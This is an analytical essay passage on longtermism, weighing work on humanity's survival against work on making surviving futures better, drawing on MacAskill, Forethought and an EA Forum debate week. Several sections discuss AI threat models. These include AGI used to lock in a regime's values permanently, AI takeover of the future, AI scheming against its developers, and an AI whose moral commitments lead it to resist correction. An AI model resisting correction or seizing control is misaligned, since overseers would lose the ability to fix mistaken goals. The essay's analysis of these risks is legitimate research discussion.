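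We don't know the true rate, and our uncertainty makes the expected duration much longer. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that the effect has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, but allow a 1 per cent chance that it lasts a billion years. The expected duration is then about 10 million years, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. MacAskill quotes Carl Shulman making a similar point about extinction, that the lowest plausible rate dominates the average over long periods. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism holds up well if we maximise expected value, but that on some views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

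The objection therefore requires near certainty that the change will never stop, which a record of constant change can't provide on its own. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. Rulers have so far lost control of the future because they died, couldn't determine the next generation's values and couldn't build institutions that stayed loyal to their aims. New technology could remove all of these limits.

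### Institutions that AI enforces

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed mechanism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In MacAskill's version of their argument, a government or alliance that no outsider can challenge wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then lets the AGI run the country, or builds all its military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't.

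The government also stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy them all. The enforcing systems will change as they learn, so the government reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could inspect the other's robots and confirm that they would obey it.

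Rulers might not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders secure power for ten years, use that time to secure twenty more, then forty, and so on. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, the regime has about a 6 per cent chance of completing 27 steps, by which time it would have lasted more than a billion years. A regime with a constant 1 per cent chance of falling each year has practically no chance of lasting even 10,000 years. The first regime is more likely to last because it gets safer over time, which the AI technology would have to make possible.

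MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have started such a process. Their liberal values have survived for about 250 years in modified form. If the United States builds superintelligence first and AI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have shaped the far future roughly as they wished. This is only a possible success, since 250 years is very short compared with a billion years.

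Rulers could also lock in values without a written constitution. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have staffed the whole Politburo, army and police with copies of himself. A later dictator could design citizens who sincerely approve of the regime, and would then not need to watch them. Even in a free society, parents and companies might give all new minds the moral views of the day. People there might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics.

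People would very probably try to fix a society's values forever if they had the means, which nobody has had so far. Rulers have often tried to stamp out rival beliefs, as when Pope Innocent III's crusade killed about 200,000 people to eliminate the Cathar sect.

### Claims on the stars

Lock-in could happen without a world government if defending territory becomes much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them. But if defenders still had the advantage once a civilisation had invented everything it could, no new technology would take that advantage away, and each group could keep its territory for as long as it liked.

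Forethought thinks this could happen with star systems. Sending small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If whoever reached a star system first could keep it, whoever was most powerful when the craft left would own almost everything indefinitely. If governments auctioned the star systems instead, whoever was richest at the time would own them. Owners might later trade or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

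A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of these arguments, objected that settlements around different stars would drift apart culturally because messages travel no faster than light. This is a good objection to a single galactic culture, but not to a permanent division of the stars between owners, which requires no contact between them. Each settlement could also keep its own copy of the original AGI to check against, although the objection would apply again if those copies could be corrupted or ignored.

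In the EA Forum version of the summary, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. In such an explosion, AI would rapidly speed up its own improvement and bring many of these technologies in quick succession. He also estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

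These are personal judgements, and MacAskill says he isn't confident that the events will occur. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse said he was "certainly not confident" that our effects could persist for millions of years, but found it plausible enough to influence priorities. Even if MacAskill's estimate is right, it concerns how much will be settled this century, and any of us might have little or no influence over how it is settled.

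### Knowing which way to push

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that for most choices our evidence about the distant future is so weak that possible benefits and harms roughly cancel. He allows exceptions, such as searching for asteroids that might hit Earth. His argument applies even if effects last forever, because a permanent effect that is as likely to be bad as good has an expected value of zero.

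During the debate week Tremlett organised, Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, made a similar case against steering in particular. He argued that we know the most plausible causes of extinction and at least some ways to avoid them, if only by not causing them ourselves, but that the futures in which we survive are open-ended and have no single "control knob" for their value. Most attempts at steering would probably help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and we don't know how likely each one is. There is also very little evidence that anyone has deliberately guided a civilisation over thousands of years.

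NunoSempere, a commenter, thought Manheim overstated how well we understand extinction. The review Manheim relied on describes extinction-level events as historically very unlikely or entirely unprecedented, and says this creates deep uncertainty. Manheim answered that the most important risks are unprecedented because humans would cause them. If so, survival work has no track record of preventing extinctions either. Its advantage is that we can at least recognise success, since a vaccine or an air filter that stops a pandemic is good in nearly every future we can imagine.

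NickLaing agreed with Manheim's doubts about speculative plans, but listed movements that had deliberately improved the future, including those to abolish slavery, win women's suffrage and ban poison gas. These movements worked by changing the laws and norms of their own time. They show that people can judge the right direction and make improvements that last for generations, but not that such improvements last for millions of years. The campaigners also had the advantage of victims who could say what was wrong.

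Others replied that AI would let us steer the future. Tyler John argued that we could build powerful, effectively immortal AI agents whose goals we understand and whose development we can predict. With no rivals, these agents would determine what happens in the reachable universe, so we could predictably determine it by choosing their goals. Derek Shiller argued more generally that better technology could help us design institutions that keep their aims, even though human variation and outside events have eroded the aims of past institutions.

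Manheim replied that John was describing AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what we intend, which most people class as work on existential risk. He thought that without much more progress on alignment, powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee a very bad outcome. John suggested some safer designs, such as systems whose behaviour programmers could verify. But even a perfectly reliable agent only ensures that its goal persists, so if its makers choose the wrong goal, it will pursue that goal for a billion years.

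John also argued that survival work needs predictions too. Anyone who wants humanity to survive for the sake of the far future must have some view of what the survivors will do, and might then find ways to influence it. Manheim said that people can oppose extinction without any such view, for instance because they care mainly about the next two or three centuries. That is true of many people, but longtermists can't avoid the question this way, because they want humanity to survive for the sake of what comes after those centuries.

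Concentration of power shows how hard it can be to know the right direction. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* includes preventing autocracy among its main proposals, and MacAskill gives strong reasons for it. People who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, they needn't listen to critics, and they end the trade between moral views that might otherwise produce a great future. Yet in the comments on the series' launch post, he said he felt "really torn" about centralisation. If value is linear in resources, a real chance of a near-best future under one ruler could be better than a guarantee of a merely acceptable future. If value is a product of many factors, a single decision-maker makes it more likely that all the factors go well at once, which raises the average value.

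MacAskill still leans strongly towards liberal, decentralised societies, and most people would agree with him. But the arguments from linear value and multiplied factors, which make it seem so important to influence which good future comes about, also make it less certain which one to aim for.

### How much more work would achieve

The case for steering depends partly on how few people are doing it. MacAskill and Trammell point out that most people badly want not to die. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to cut the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all by a tenth of a percentage point. They spend far less than that, but will probably spend more as the dangers become clearer. There is no comparable latent demand for good decisions about distant galaxies. This is the main reason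 MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, a "rough guesstimate" that counts both money and labour, adjusted for quality.

The hidden demand for survival may be harder to turn into protection than MacAskill and Trammell suggest. One commenter on the launch post noted that an AI company which refuses to take risks doesn't stop its rivals from taking them, so people who all want to live could still fail to protect themselves. The estimate also depends on what counts as work on Flourishing. Many people already oppose dictatorship, but very few study how to prevent military coups carried out with AI, and MacAskill and Trammell think the best opportunities may be in the neglected part of the problem.

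The lack of demand is also a reason for pessimism. Telling people about a danger they already want to avoid may be much easier than making them care about something new. People may even resist if, for instance, giving AIs welfare rights would cost them money. Many survival projects also need no one's permission. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers, and a company can invest in making its AI safe. But laws about digital minds or space usually require governments to agree, often internationally.

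Timing creates two further problems. Decisions about deep space will come later than the threats to survival, perhaps when AI can do most of the thinking, so early human work on them may be irrelevant or have unpredictable effects. Work on nearer decisions may come too late, because a new field takes years to produce results. MacAskill and Trammell say the most neglected areas look comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

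MacAskill and Trammell's most general reason for optimism is that tractability varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources solves an equal share of a problem, typically 10 per cent. If a problem were ten times more tractable than this, one doubling would solve all of it, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. If it were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve 1 per cent, and solving a tenth of the problem would take about a thousand times the present resources. They conclude that problems which seem at all tractable often lie within about a factor of 100 of one another in tractability.

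The argument's upper limit holds, since nobody can solve more than all of a problem. But a doubling could mathematically solve as little as a millionth of one. For the lower limit, they rely on the observation that hopeless problems are usually either impossible in theory or without any plan of attack. They think neither is true of the parts of Flourishing they recommend, whereas Manheim thinks we have no plan of attack for steering in general. Logarithmic returns also imply that extra work always helps at least a little, but Manheim's main worry is that it might do harm.

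The argument gives absurd results when very few people work on a problem. *The case for trying to make good futures better* estimates that about twelve people are working towards a near-best future, which is surely a rough figure. Taken literally, it implies that twelve new recruits would double the effort. Even if each doubling removed only 1 per cent of the shortfall, they would raise F from 10 to 10.9 per cent. With S at 80 per cent, that would be as good as cutting existential risk this century from 20 to about 13 per cent, which nobody should expect from twelve recruits.

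Either returns aren't logarithmic at such low levels, or the twelve aren't the only people working on the problem. Judges, teachers and campaigners for democracy may also be improving the long-term future, even if they never think about it. If we count them, doubling the total effort would be enormously expensive, and Flourishing would be much less neglected than it looks.

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that when hardly anyone has tried to solve a problem, we can't be confident that it is hard. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Flourishing is as tractable as Survival, its expected tractability is at least a tenth of Survival's. They add that Flourishing contains many different problems, which are unlikely to all be intractable. But these problems share some difficulties. If effects don't last, or if we can't tell good changes from bad ones, work on space law, AI rights and dictatorship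 will all be less tractable.

MacAskill and Trammell find the history of AI safety more persuasive than these general arguments. About a decade ago there was almost nowhere to work on AI takeover, and they were very sceptical. Since then, researchers have clarified the problem and founded dozens of organisations. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether all this had made anyone safer. The question is fair, because a field can absorb money and talent without reducing the risk. Even with this history, MacAskill and Trammell rate Flourishing as much less tractable than Survival.

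These doubts about tractability matter even if the stakes are very high. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that if the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might be 10<sup>20</sup> times worse than a near-best one, so Flourishing would probably matter more even if it were extremely intractable. But that ratio applies only to fixing every factor. Suppose there are 66 independent factors that each average one half, so the average future is worth about 10<sup>-20</sup> of the best. Perfecting one factor would double that value, while removing a 20 per cent existential risk would multiply it by 1.25. Perfecting one factor would therefore add four times as much value as removing the risk, which is a large advantage, but one that low tractability could outweigh.

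### What the proposals would do

In the EA Forum version of *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill accepts that the case for this work "stands or falls" with the concrete actions available, and he presents the actions he lists as only potential ones. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists six priorities: preventing autocracy, governing the projects that build superintelligence, governing deep space, shaping the character of AI, developing AI rights, and improving AI for reasoning and coordination.

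One of the simplest proposals in MacAskill's essay is to give major new laws and institutions an expiry date. A law on AI rights might lapse after 20 years unless legislators renewed it, or after computers had done a certain amount of work, in case AI made 20 years feel like centuries. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The founders of Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

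If the proposal succeeds, people who understand digital minds much better than we do will be free to replace our first attempt at a law. Intelsat shows that temporary terms can make agreement easier, but it doesn't show that the later agreement will be wiser. MacAskill admits that groups might put a great deal of resources into competing for influence when the law is up for renewal. His own account of escape velocity also suggests that, if ten years in power are enough to secure twenty more, a government could entrench itself long before a 20-year law expires.

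A second proposal, which MacAskill credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, is to add a clause to new space laws or treaties. The clause would make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to own anything there, conditional on international agreement. Almost nobody has a stake in the question yet, so campaigners might meet little resistance. Meanwhile, lawyers could set precedents by settling smaller disputes, such as which private uses of space resources violate the Outer Space Treaty. A 2015 US law already lets American citizens and companies own what they extract from asteroids.

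Even if the clause got into a treaty, countries would still have to obey it. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign has a 1 per cent chance of getting the clause into a treaty, that countries then have a 5 per cent chance of obeying it when they can reach the stars, and that obeying it would make the surviving future 2 per cent better. The expected improvement is one part in 100,000. With S at 80 per cent, a survival project would do as much good by cutting existential risk by about one in 125,000. This might be good value for money if the campaign is small. But if the clause held back responsible countries while others ignored it, it could make the future worse, and the same calculation would give an expected loss.

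Moorhouse agrees that we shouldn't expect binding space treaties to hold. Forethought still runs a research programme on space, partly because some policies don't depend on treaties and partly because satellites and orbital data centres could affect how AI develops. Moorhouse doesn't think space governance should be effective altruism's next big cause.

The character of AI offers a more immediate opportunity, because companies are already choosing what values to give their systems. MacAskill wants AI to care about doing good, as well as to accept correction and supervision. If humans stay in control, leaders will probably rely on AI advice, and he would like their AI advisers to sometimes challenge selfish plans rather than flatter the leaders who propose them. If AI takes over instead, an AI that cares somewhat about humanity might leave us a flourishing society on Earth and do something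 worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

Researchers can measure early progress on this, for example by testing whether a model objects to a harmful request from someone powerful. They can't yet test whether a much more capable successor would keep the same character, or whether leaders would listen to it. Work on the subject has continued. MacAskill's page at Forethought lists two March 2026 essays on AI character and prosocial behaviour, and another on concrete projects to prepare for AGI. Outside Forethought, *Here Are The Pathways* has been followed by Formation Research, an organisation its author started to study how lock-in might happen. These are signs that the field is growing, much like the early signs in AI safety, but it is too soon to tell whether it can change the future.

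## Do the same actions serve both aims?

Some actions mainly serve one aim. An air filter that stops a virus would do little to improve anyone's values, and a treaty clause about space would do little to keep humanity alive. Most of what longtermists work on is harder to assign to one aim. The view that only the reasons change requires the best action for survival to also be the best, or nearly the best, for reaching the best futures. If it is, longtermists don't have to settle how the two aims compare, because they would do the same thing either way.

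### Why one action might do both

Harling classed work on AI risk, engineered diseases and international cooperation as a way to raise p, the chance that humanity reaches existential security. On that view, such work makes the best future more likely only by making survival more likely. A commenter, Jack, thought AI didn't fit the division. He thought friendly superintelligent AI might be one of the best ways to reach both the best future and security, which he didn't trust humans to reach by themselves. If so, making AI go well would remove one danger, help with the others, and improve what came afterwards.

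A commenter on Tremlett's announcement of the 2025 debate week thought preventing AI takeover might be the most valuable work for both aims, and argued that such overlap is quite normal, though it may seem too convenient. When one event threatens both our survival and the quality of our lives afterwards, preventing it serves both aims. A serious car crash, for example, might kill you or leave you badly injured, and throughout history, cities that lost wars risked both massacre and subjection.

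Other users made similar points about institutions in the week's *Discussion Thread*. One said that promoting democracy would help both causes, and that it wasn't clear which it would help more. Another supported pausing AI development mainly to prevent intense suffering, but thought that public arguments for a pause would be more effective if they presented it as a way to reduce existential risk. A voter named Owen, probably the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, partly rejected the question because "a lot of work people do has impacts on both things".

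*Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* goes further. It lists some activities that might improve the future without doing as much for survival, such as spreading good values and reducing the risk of worst-case futures. But Cotton-Barratt thought these had less leverage, even for improving the future, than activities that serve both aims. If he is right, someone who cared only about Flourishing would still choose work that also helps humanity survive. He offered this as an impression, though, and confirming it would require estimates for particular projects.

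Advocates of better futures also recommend a good deal of familiar work. *The case for trying to make good futures better* lists eleven ways to help the future flourish, including regulating AI for safety, preventing AI from scheming against its developers, slowing the intelligence explosion, and preventing catastrophes too small to cause extinction. Someone could do any of these four solely to reduce existential risk.

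### Different versions of the same work

Harling called Jack's comment "a really great point", but replied that each of the three reasons would lead us to influence AI slightly differently. If we only wanted to remove the danger from AI, we could stop developing it, but we would lose its other benefits. If we wanted help with other dangers, we would need useful AI, but it might not guide humanity towards the best future. AI would need exactly the right aims to do that. Harling expected a lot of practical work to serve all three purposes, but thought someone who considered one reason much more important than the others might choose a specific type of AI work.

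Jack answered that nobody was going to stop AI development, and that useful AI was already getting plenty of attention. He also doubted that making AI "maximally-aligned" would take different work from making it aligned at all. This last claim matters most to whether the same actions serve both aims. If researchers find a way to make AI reliably pursue whatever aims its developers choose, the same research helps with survival and with the best futures. But somebody still has to choose the aims. An AI that always obeys its owner could keep humanity alive under a dictator. An AI with its own moral commitments might refuse to help a dictator, but it might also resist correction if those commitments were mistaken. So the two purposes, though both are called alignment work, can require different designs.

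Projects outside AI can also be carried out in different ways. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* contrasted billionaires who build shelters and hoard resources with countries that solve their biggest problems together. Either approach might save humanity, but the two would probably leave different people in charge.

Even a small difference of this kind can decide which project is better. On MacAskill's figures for S and F, a project that raises S by one percentage point without changing F raises the expected value of the future from 8 to 8.1 per cent of the best feasible future. Suppose a second project raises S by only 0.9 points but also raises F by 0.05 points, because it strengthens cooperation between countries. The expected value then rises to about 8.13 per cent, a gain roughly 30 per cent larger. If the second project lowered F by 0.05 points instead, the expected value would rise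 to only about 8.05 per cent.

Nobody can measure a change of a twentieth of a point in F, but we can often guess whether a project will spread power or concentrate it. The example suggests that such guesses should influence which survival projects we choose. A longtermist who accepted this might stay in the same field for her whole career but choose different projects within it.

### When a project changes category without changing

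People also disagree about how far the same actions serve both aims because they mean different things by "extinction". Human extinction means that no humans or descendants of humans, including uploaded minds, are left. Total extinction means that no intelligent life from Earth is left. Existential catastrophe is different from both, since it can happen while humans are still alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that human extinction doesn't guarantee an existential catastrophe either. If conscious AIs replaced us and built a wonderful civilisation, there might not be one.

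The difference matters most for AI takeover. AIs that killed every human would still be intelligent life from Earth, and they might settle the galaxy. If "survival" means that intelligent life from Earth avoids total extinction, it would survive the takeover, and preventing the takeover would count as improving a future in which it survives. If "survival" means avoiding existential catastrophe, and the AIs' civilisation would be nearly worthless, preventing the takeover would count as survival work.

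Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of total extinction, a 10 per cent chance that AIs with worthless aims take over, and an 89 per cent chance of a human-led future that is on average 10 per cent as good as the best feasible. The expected value is 8.9 per cent of the best feasible. A project cuts the chance of takeover to 9 per cent and raises the chance of a human-led future to 90 per cent, so the expected value rises to 9 per cent. The two definitions describe this project as follows:

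| What counts as failing to survive | S before and after | F before and after | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total extinction or a worthless takeover | 89% to 90% | 10% to 10% | 0.1 points |
| Total extinction only | 99% to 99% | 8.99% to 9.09% | 0.1 points |

All the project's value comes from Survival on the broader definition and from Flourishing on the narrower one. The project and its benefit are the same either way, so a donor has no reason to care which definition we use.

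But the definition does affect what general claims about priorities mean. "We should do more to improve the futures where we survive" could mean more work on AI takeover, which dozens of organisations already work on, or on space law, which hardly any do. MacAskill and Trammell count a future worth almost nothing as a failure to survive, so a takeover by AIs with worthless aims belongs under Survival in their comparison. If the AIs instead built a civilisation 2 per cent as good as the best feasible one, MacAskill and Trammell would count that as survival with a low level of Flourishing.

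The argument from car crashes also depends partly on how survival is defined. If only total extinction counts as a failure to survive, preventing takeover improves both S and F, because a takeover might end all intelligent life or might leave a poor future behind. If a takeover that leaves a worthless future also counts as a failure to survive, preventing it raises S but does not in itself raise F. Any increase in F then has to come from what aligned AI does for the survivors, as Jack argued.

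### The Existential Choices Debate Week

These difficulties arose in the EA Forum's debate week of 17–23 March 2025, which compared reducing the chance of "our extinction" with increasing the value of futures where we survive. Tremlett, the organiser, defined "our" to mean all intelligent life from Earth. Users voted on the forum's front page by placing their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and could attach a comment. These comments also appeared in a discussion thread, where users could argue with one another and change their votes.

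The forum also held a two-hour written symposium, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), where any user could ask questions. The event's index page, *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), lists 16 posts, with 175 comments on the discussion thread and 154 on the symposium.

Tremlett treated the two aims as mutually exclusive, so increasing the value of the future meant increasing it by some means other than preventing extinction. Otherwise, anyone who thought preventing extinction was the best way to make the future more valuable would have had to vote neutral. But the commenter who thought preventing takeover might be best for both aims pointed out that anyone with this view would have to compare the value of an action with itself. Tremlett suggested that such people agree with the statement if they thought the work's value came mostly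 from avoiding extinction, and disagree if they thought it came from improving the future in some other way.

Two people could therefore want to fund the same project but vote at opposite ends of the scale. Because votes under this rule recorded people's reasons, the result is a poor guide to what they would do.

Voters also used different definitions of extinction. One user in the *Discussion Thread* voted "fairly strongly agree" after deliberately ignoring the official definition, because it implied that an AI could kill every human without causing extinction. A commenter on Tremlett's announcement guessed that only about a third of takeovers by misaligned AI would kill basically all humans within a century, and thought the answer depended entirely on whether the other takeovers counted as extinction.

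During the week, Tremlett considered changing the definition of extinction to include replacement by AIs without consciousness or moral value. A user objected that people who disagreed about what was valuable would then disagree about what counted as extinction. MacAskill proposed replacing the two aims with four: ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has a future at all, making human-controlled futures more likely, making human-controlled futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better. The same user suggested grouping the first two together and the last two together, which puts preventing AI takeover back under survival, where most people had always put it.

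The comments are more informative than the vote. Many people favoured preventing extinction because they doubted that anyone could improve the long-term future in other ways, though some of them thought better futures mattered more. Many on the other side feared a future full of suffering. One user put the chance of total extinction this century at around 1 per cent and thought a good transition to artificial life mattered more. In the symposium, one participant considered lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, while another's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. The commenters chose to take part, so their comments are better evidence of the range of reasons than of how common each one is.

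jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, questioned whether the debate was worth having in public. The post argued that few interventions differ predictably in which aim they serve, and that wider support for preventing existential risks would mostly do both. It also warned that discussing such trade-offs could make the movement look out of touch with almost everyone else who tries to do good. The claim about interventions may be roughly right about existing projects, since so many of them concern AI. But people who want to improve the future in other ways mostly propose to start new projects, so a list of existing ones will contain few examples.

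### Suspicious convergence

The arguments for overlap show that one action can be good for both aims, but not that the same action is best for both. Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines that Oliver tells Eleanor to donate to the opera because this is the best way to promote the arts. When she says she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that donating to the opera is the best way to promote that too. Eleanor should be surprised, and she might suspect that Oliver just likes opera.

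Lewis gives two reasons why the best option for one purpose is seldom the best for another, even when options that are good for one are usually good for the other. One is specialisation. People who run fast can usually throw far, but elite runners and elite throwers train differently. The other is chance. Only one option is best for the first purpose, but many are nearly as good, and one of those will probably be better for the second.

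How much we lose by choosing projects for the wrong aim depends on how closely the two aims are correlated. Suppose we score 100 projects for Survival and for Flourishing, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. If the correlation is 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match), the best project for Survival will on average be 90 per cent as far above the mean for Flourishing as the best project for Flourishing. If the correlation is 0.5, it will be only half as far above the mean.

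That assumes benefits rise linearly with scores. If each additional standard deviation in score instead multiplies the benefit by ten, the best project for Survival will typically do about 56 per cent as much for Flourishing as the best Flourishing project when the correlation is 0.9, and about 6 per cent when it is 0.5. So a longtermist who thinks projects differ by orders of magnitude can say her survival project is nearly the best for both aims only if the correlation is very high.

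Lewis also argues that accepting an important new consideration should usually change some of a person's choices, and that if she only finds new reasons for what she was already doing, she should suspect herself of bias. This warning applies to a longtermist who once aimed at any good future and now aims at the best ones, but has kept all her priorities. Lewis's examples were people who had worked on global poverty or animal welfare, came to accept the importance of the far future, and decided that their old cause was also the best way to improve it. He couldn't think of good examples among people already working on the far future, and thought this might reflect his own bias.

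None of this proves the longtermist wrong. Lewis stresses that a biased person can be right, and says coincidences are less surprising when there are few options or the purposes are closely linked. If the two aims were linked as directly as those in the car crash example, it would be no coincidence that the same actions serve both.

She could also say that survival is the more practical guide, even though it is only a proxy for what she wants. Lewis allows that a proxy can work better than a direct search when the real target is hard enough to estimate. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* was optimistic about the best research on making the future more valuable, but expected most of the work people would actually do with that aim to be "confused/doomed". If so, someone who chooses projects by their effect on survival might do more for the best futures than someone who aims at them directly.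 But she would still have to show that survival is a better proxy than, say, the strength of democratic institutions. Lewis complains that people who defend their old cause this way tend not to make that comparison.

### Six actions compared

The table rates six actions by how much each would change, if it succeeded, the probability of existential catastrophe (existential impact) and the value of futures without such a catastrophe (trajectory impact). The ratings don't include how hard each action is, and an AI takeover that leads to a worthless future counts as an existential catastrophe.

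| Action | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | What could change the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defences | High | Low | Whether lesser pandemics do lasting damage to institutions |
| AI alignment | High | Medium | Whose aims the AI serves |
| Preventing AI-enabled seizure of power | Medium | High | How bad the regime would be, and how long it would last |
| Values given to AI | Medium | High | Whether the values persist, and whether they make AI harder to correct |
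| Rights of digital minds | Low | High | Whether digital minds are conscious, and whether rights would cost humans control |
| Space governance | Low | High | Whether anyone would obey the rules |

All the ratings are judgements, but some have more support than others. The ratings for pandemic defences follow Harling, who thought such work raises the chance of security and does not affect what happens afterwards. Their trajectory rating would be higher if preventing lesser disasters makes the world more stable while it develops advanced AI, as *The case for trying to make good futures better* suggests. The medium trajectory rating for AI alignment is a compromise between Harling's original classification and Jack's argument.

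Preventing a seizure of power has existential impact if the regime would destroy almost all the future's value, and trajectory impact if it would destroy only part of it. The ratings rest on a guess that milder regimes are more likely.

The values given to AI could affect several of the other rows. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he thought most of the near-term impact of AI character came from how it shapes other "existential-level issues", such as concentration of power. AI systems that refused to help with a coup would partly achieve the aim of the row above. Even if AI took over, good values could have existential impact by leading it to build something worthwhile, as *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* suggests they might.

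The ratings for digital minds have some support from the debate week. A commenter on Tremlett's announcement called work on digital sentience the "most distinct action", because it has little effect on extinction risk but a large effect on the value of the future. But another commenter doubted that norms of being nice to today's AI systems would make the best futures more likely, and hadn't seen anyone write up the case that they would. The low existential rating for space governance is the least certain in the table. *The case for trying to make good futures better* warns that one actor could use space to seize control early, in which case good rules could help prevent a permanent dictatorship.

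Some actions could help with one aim and harm the other. *The case for trying to make good futures better* suggests blocking chip sales to China to slow AGI development in autocracies. This could make a permanent autocracy less likely, but if it also made war more likely, it could reduce the chance of survival. In the *Discussion Thread*, Owen thought future war was the main way all intelligent life from Earth might die out.

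If these ratings are roughly right, the claim that only the reasons change is more plausible for some jobs than for others. Someone who works on AI alignment and came to care mainly about the best futures could carry on, perhaps paying more attention to whose aims the AI will serve. Someone who works on preventing seizures of power might hardly have to change at all. Someone who makes vaccines or air filters couldn't claim that pandemic defence does much for the quality of the future, so she would need to argue that it is so much easier than the other work that it still does the most good. Someone who had never considered digital minds or space law, because they seemed irrelevant to survival, would now have a reason to consider them.

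### What has changed in practice

Some researchers have already changed what they do. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had moved to research on what he calls "AGI preparedness". He was looking for neglected challenges "in the same ballpark of importance" as AI takeover and engineered viruses, so he meant to add to the list of priorities rather than replace it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote *The case for trying to make good futures better* in February 2026, says that Forethought's essays "pretty dramatically" changed his mind about the best thing to do. He now works for Forethought. The EA Forum has also held a Better Futures Highlight Week.

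These changes are small in absolute terms, since hardly anyone yet works specifically towards a near-best future. Researchers and writers can change direction more easily than organisations with staff and long-term grants, so changes in what they study are only an early sign of where money and careers might go.

Because the same projects can serve both aims, it is hard to tell whether funders and career advisers have changed what they support. A foundation could describe a grant for alignment research as existential risk reduction one year and as work on better futures the next, without changing where its money goes. It could also shift half of its AI budget from preventing takeover to preventing coups and shaping the values of AI, and still report the same total spending on existential risk. To find out whether the new arguments had changed its actions, we would have to look at which projects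 it funded and which it turned down.

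## What should people do when they disagree about which futures are best?

Harling's post also argues that which future is best depends very sensitively on a person's values, so longtermists whose values differ only slightly may want very different futures. If steering the future is the most valuable thing they can do, they should do very different work. They may even work against each other, because raising the chance of one person's best future can lower the chance of another's.

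### How similar values lead to different futures

Simulated minds are the clearest example. Suppose Ana thinks a simulated person's happiness matters as much as anyone's, and Ben thinks it doesn't matter at all. They might agree about almost every present-day moral question, since there are no simulated people yet. But on Harling's estimates, a civilisation that used the stars to run simulations would contain 10<sup>15</sup> times as many lives as one that filled the same region with biological humans. Ana would therefore think the biological future wasted nearly all of that potential, while Ben would think the simulated future was worth nothing.

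Ana and Ben's disagreement may be partly about whether simulated minds are conscious, which evidence might settle. Other disagreements are harder to settle. If two hedonists define pleasure slightly differently, and pleasure can reach very high levels, the universe with the most pleasure on one definition might have very little on the other.

One person's ideal future can look worse than extinction to other people. In a discussion of *A longtermist critique of “The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive”*, a commenter guessed that two-thirds of humanity might consider a universe full of human brains, all engineered to maximise one good, much worse than extinction. Most people would probably at least dislike such a universe.

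The problem is less serious for people whose values are easy to satisfy, because many futures would be nearly best for them. It is most serious for people who think value keeps growing with resources, who also have the strongest reason to steer the future.

### If you might be wrong about what is best

Harling gives two replies that favour keeping survival as the first priority. One is that we should be quite uncertain about our own values, and reluctant to commit to a future that may not be the best. Reducing existential risk makes the best future more likely even if we don't know which future that is.

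To see how much difference uncertainty makes, suppose humanity has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, and survivors are equally likely to choose the simulated future or the biological one. Ana can raise either the chance of survival or the chance that survivors choose the simulated future by 10 percentage points. If she is certain that simulated minds matter, and rates the simulated future at 1 and the biological one at 0, survival work adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in expected value, while steering survivors towards the simulated future adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so she should steer.

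Suppose she is only 70 per cent confident, and would rate the biological future at 1 and the simulated one at 0 if she turned out to be wrong. Survival work still gains 0.05, because survivors have an even chance of choosing the better future, whichever it is. But steering has a 30 per cent chance of making the worse future more likely, so its expected gain falls to 0.06 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.024. She should work on survival unless she is more than about 92 per cent confident.

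This result assumes that the better future has the same value whichever one it is. If Ana instead compared the futures by number of lives, the simulated future would be so much larger that a 30 per cent doubt would hardly matter, and she should still steer. People who disagree about how to compare value between moral theories will therefore disagree about how much uncertainty favours survival.

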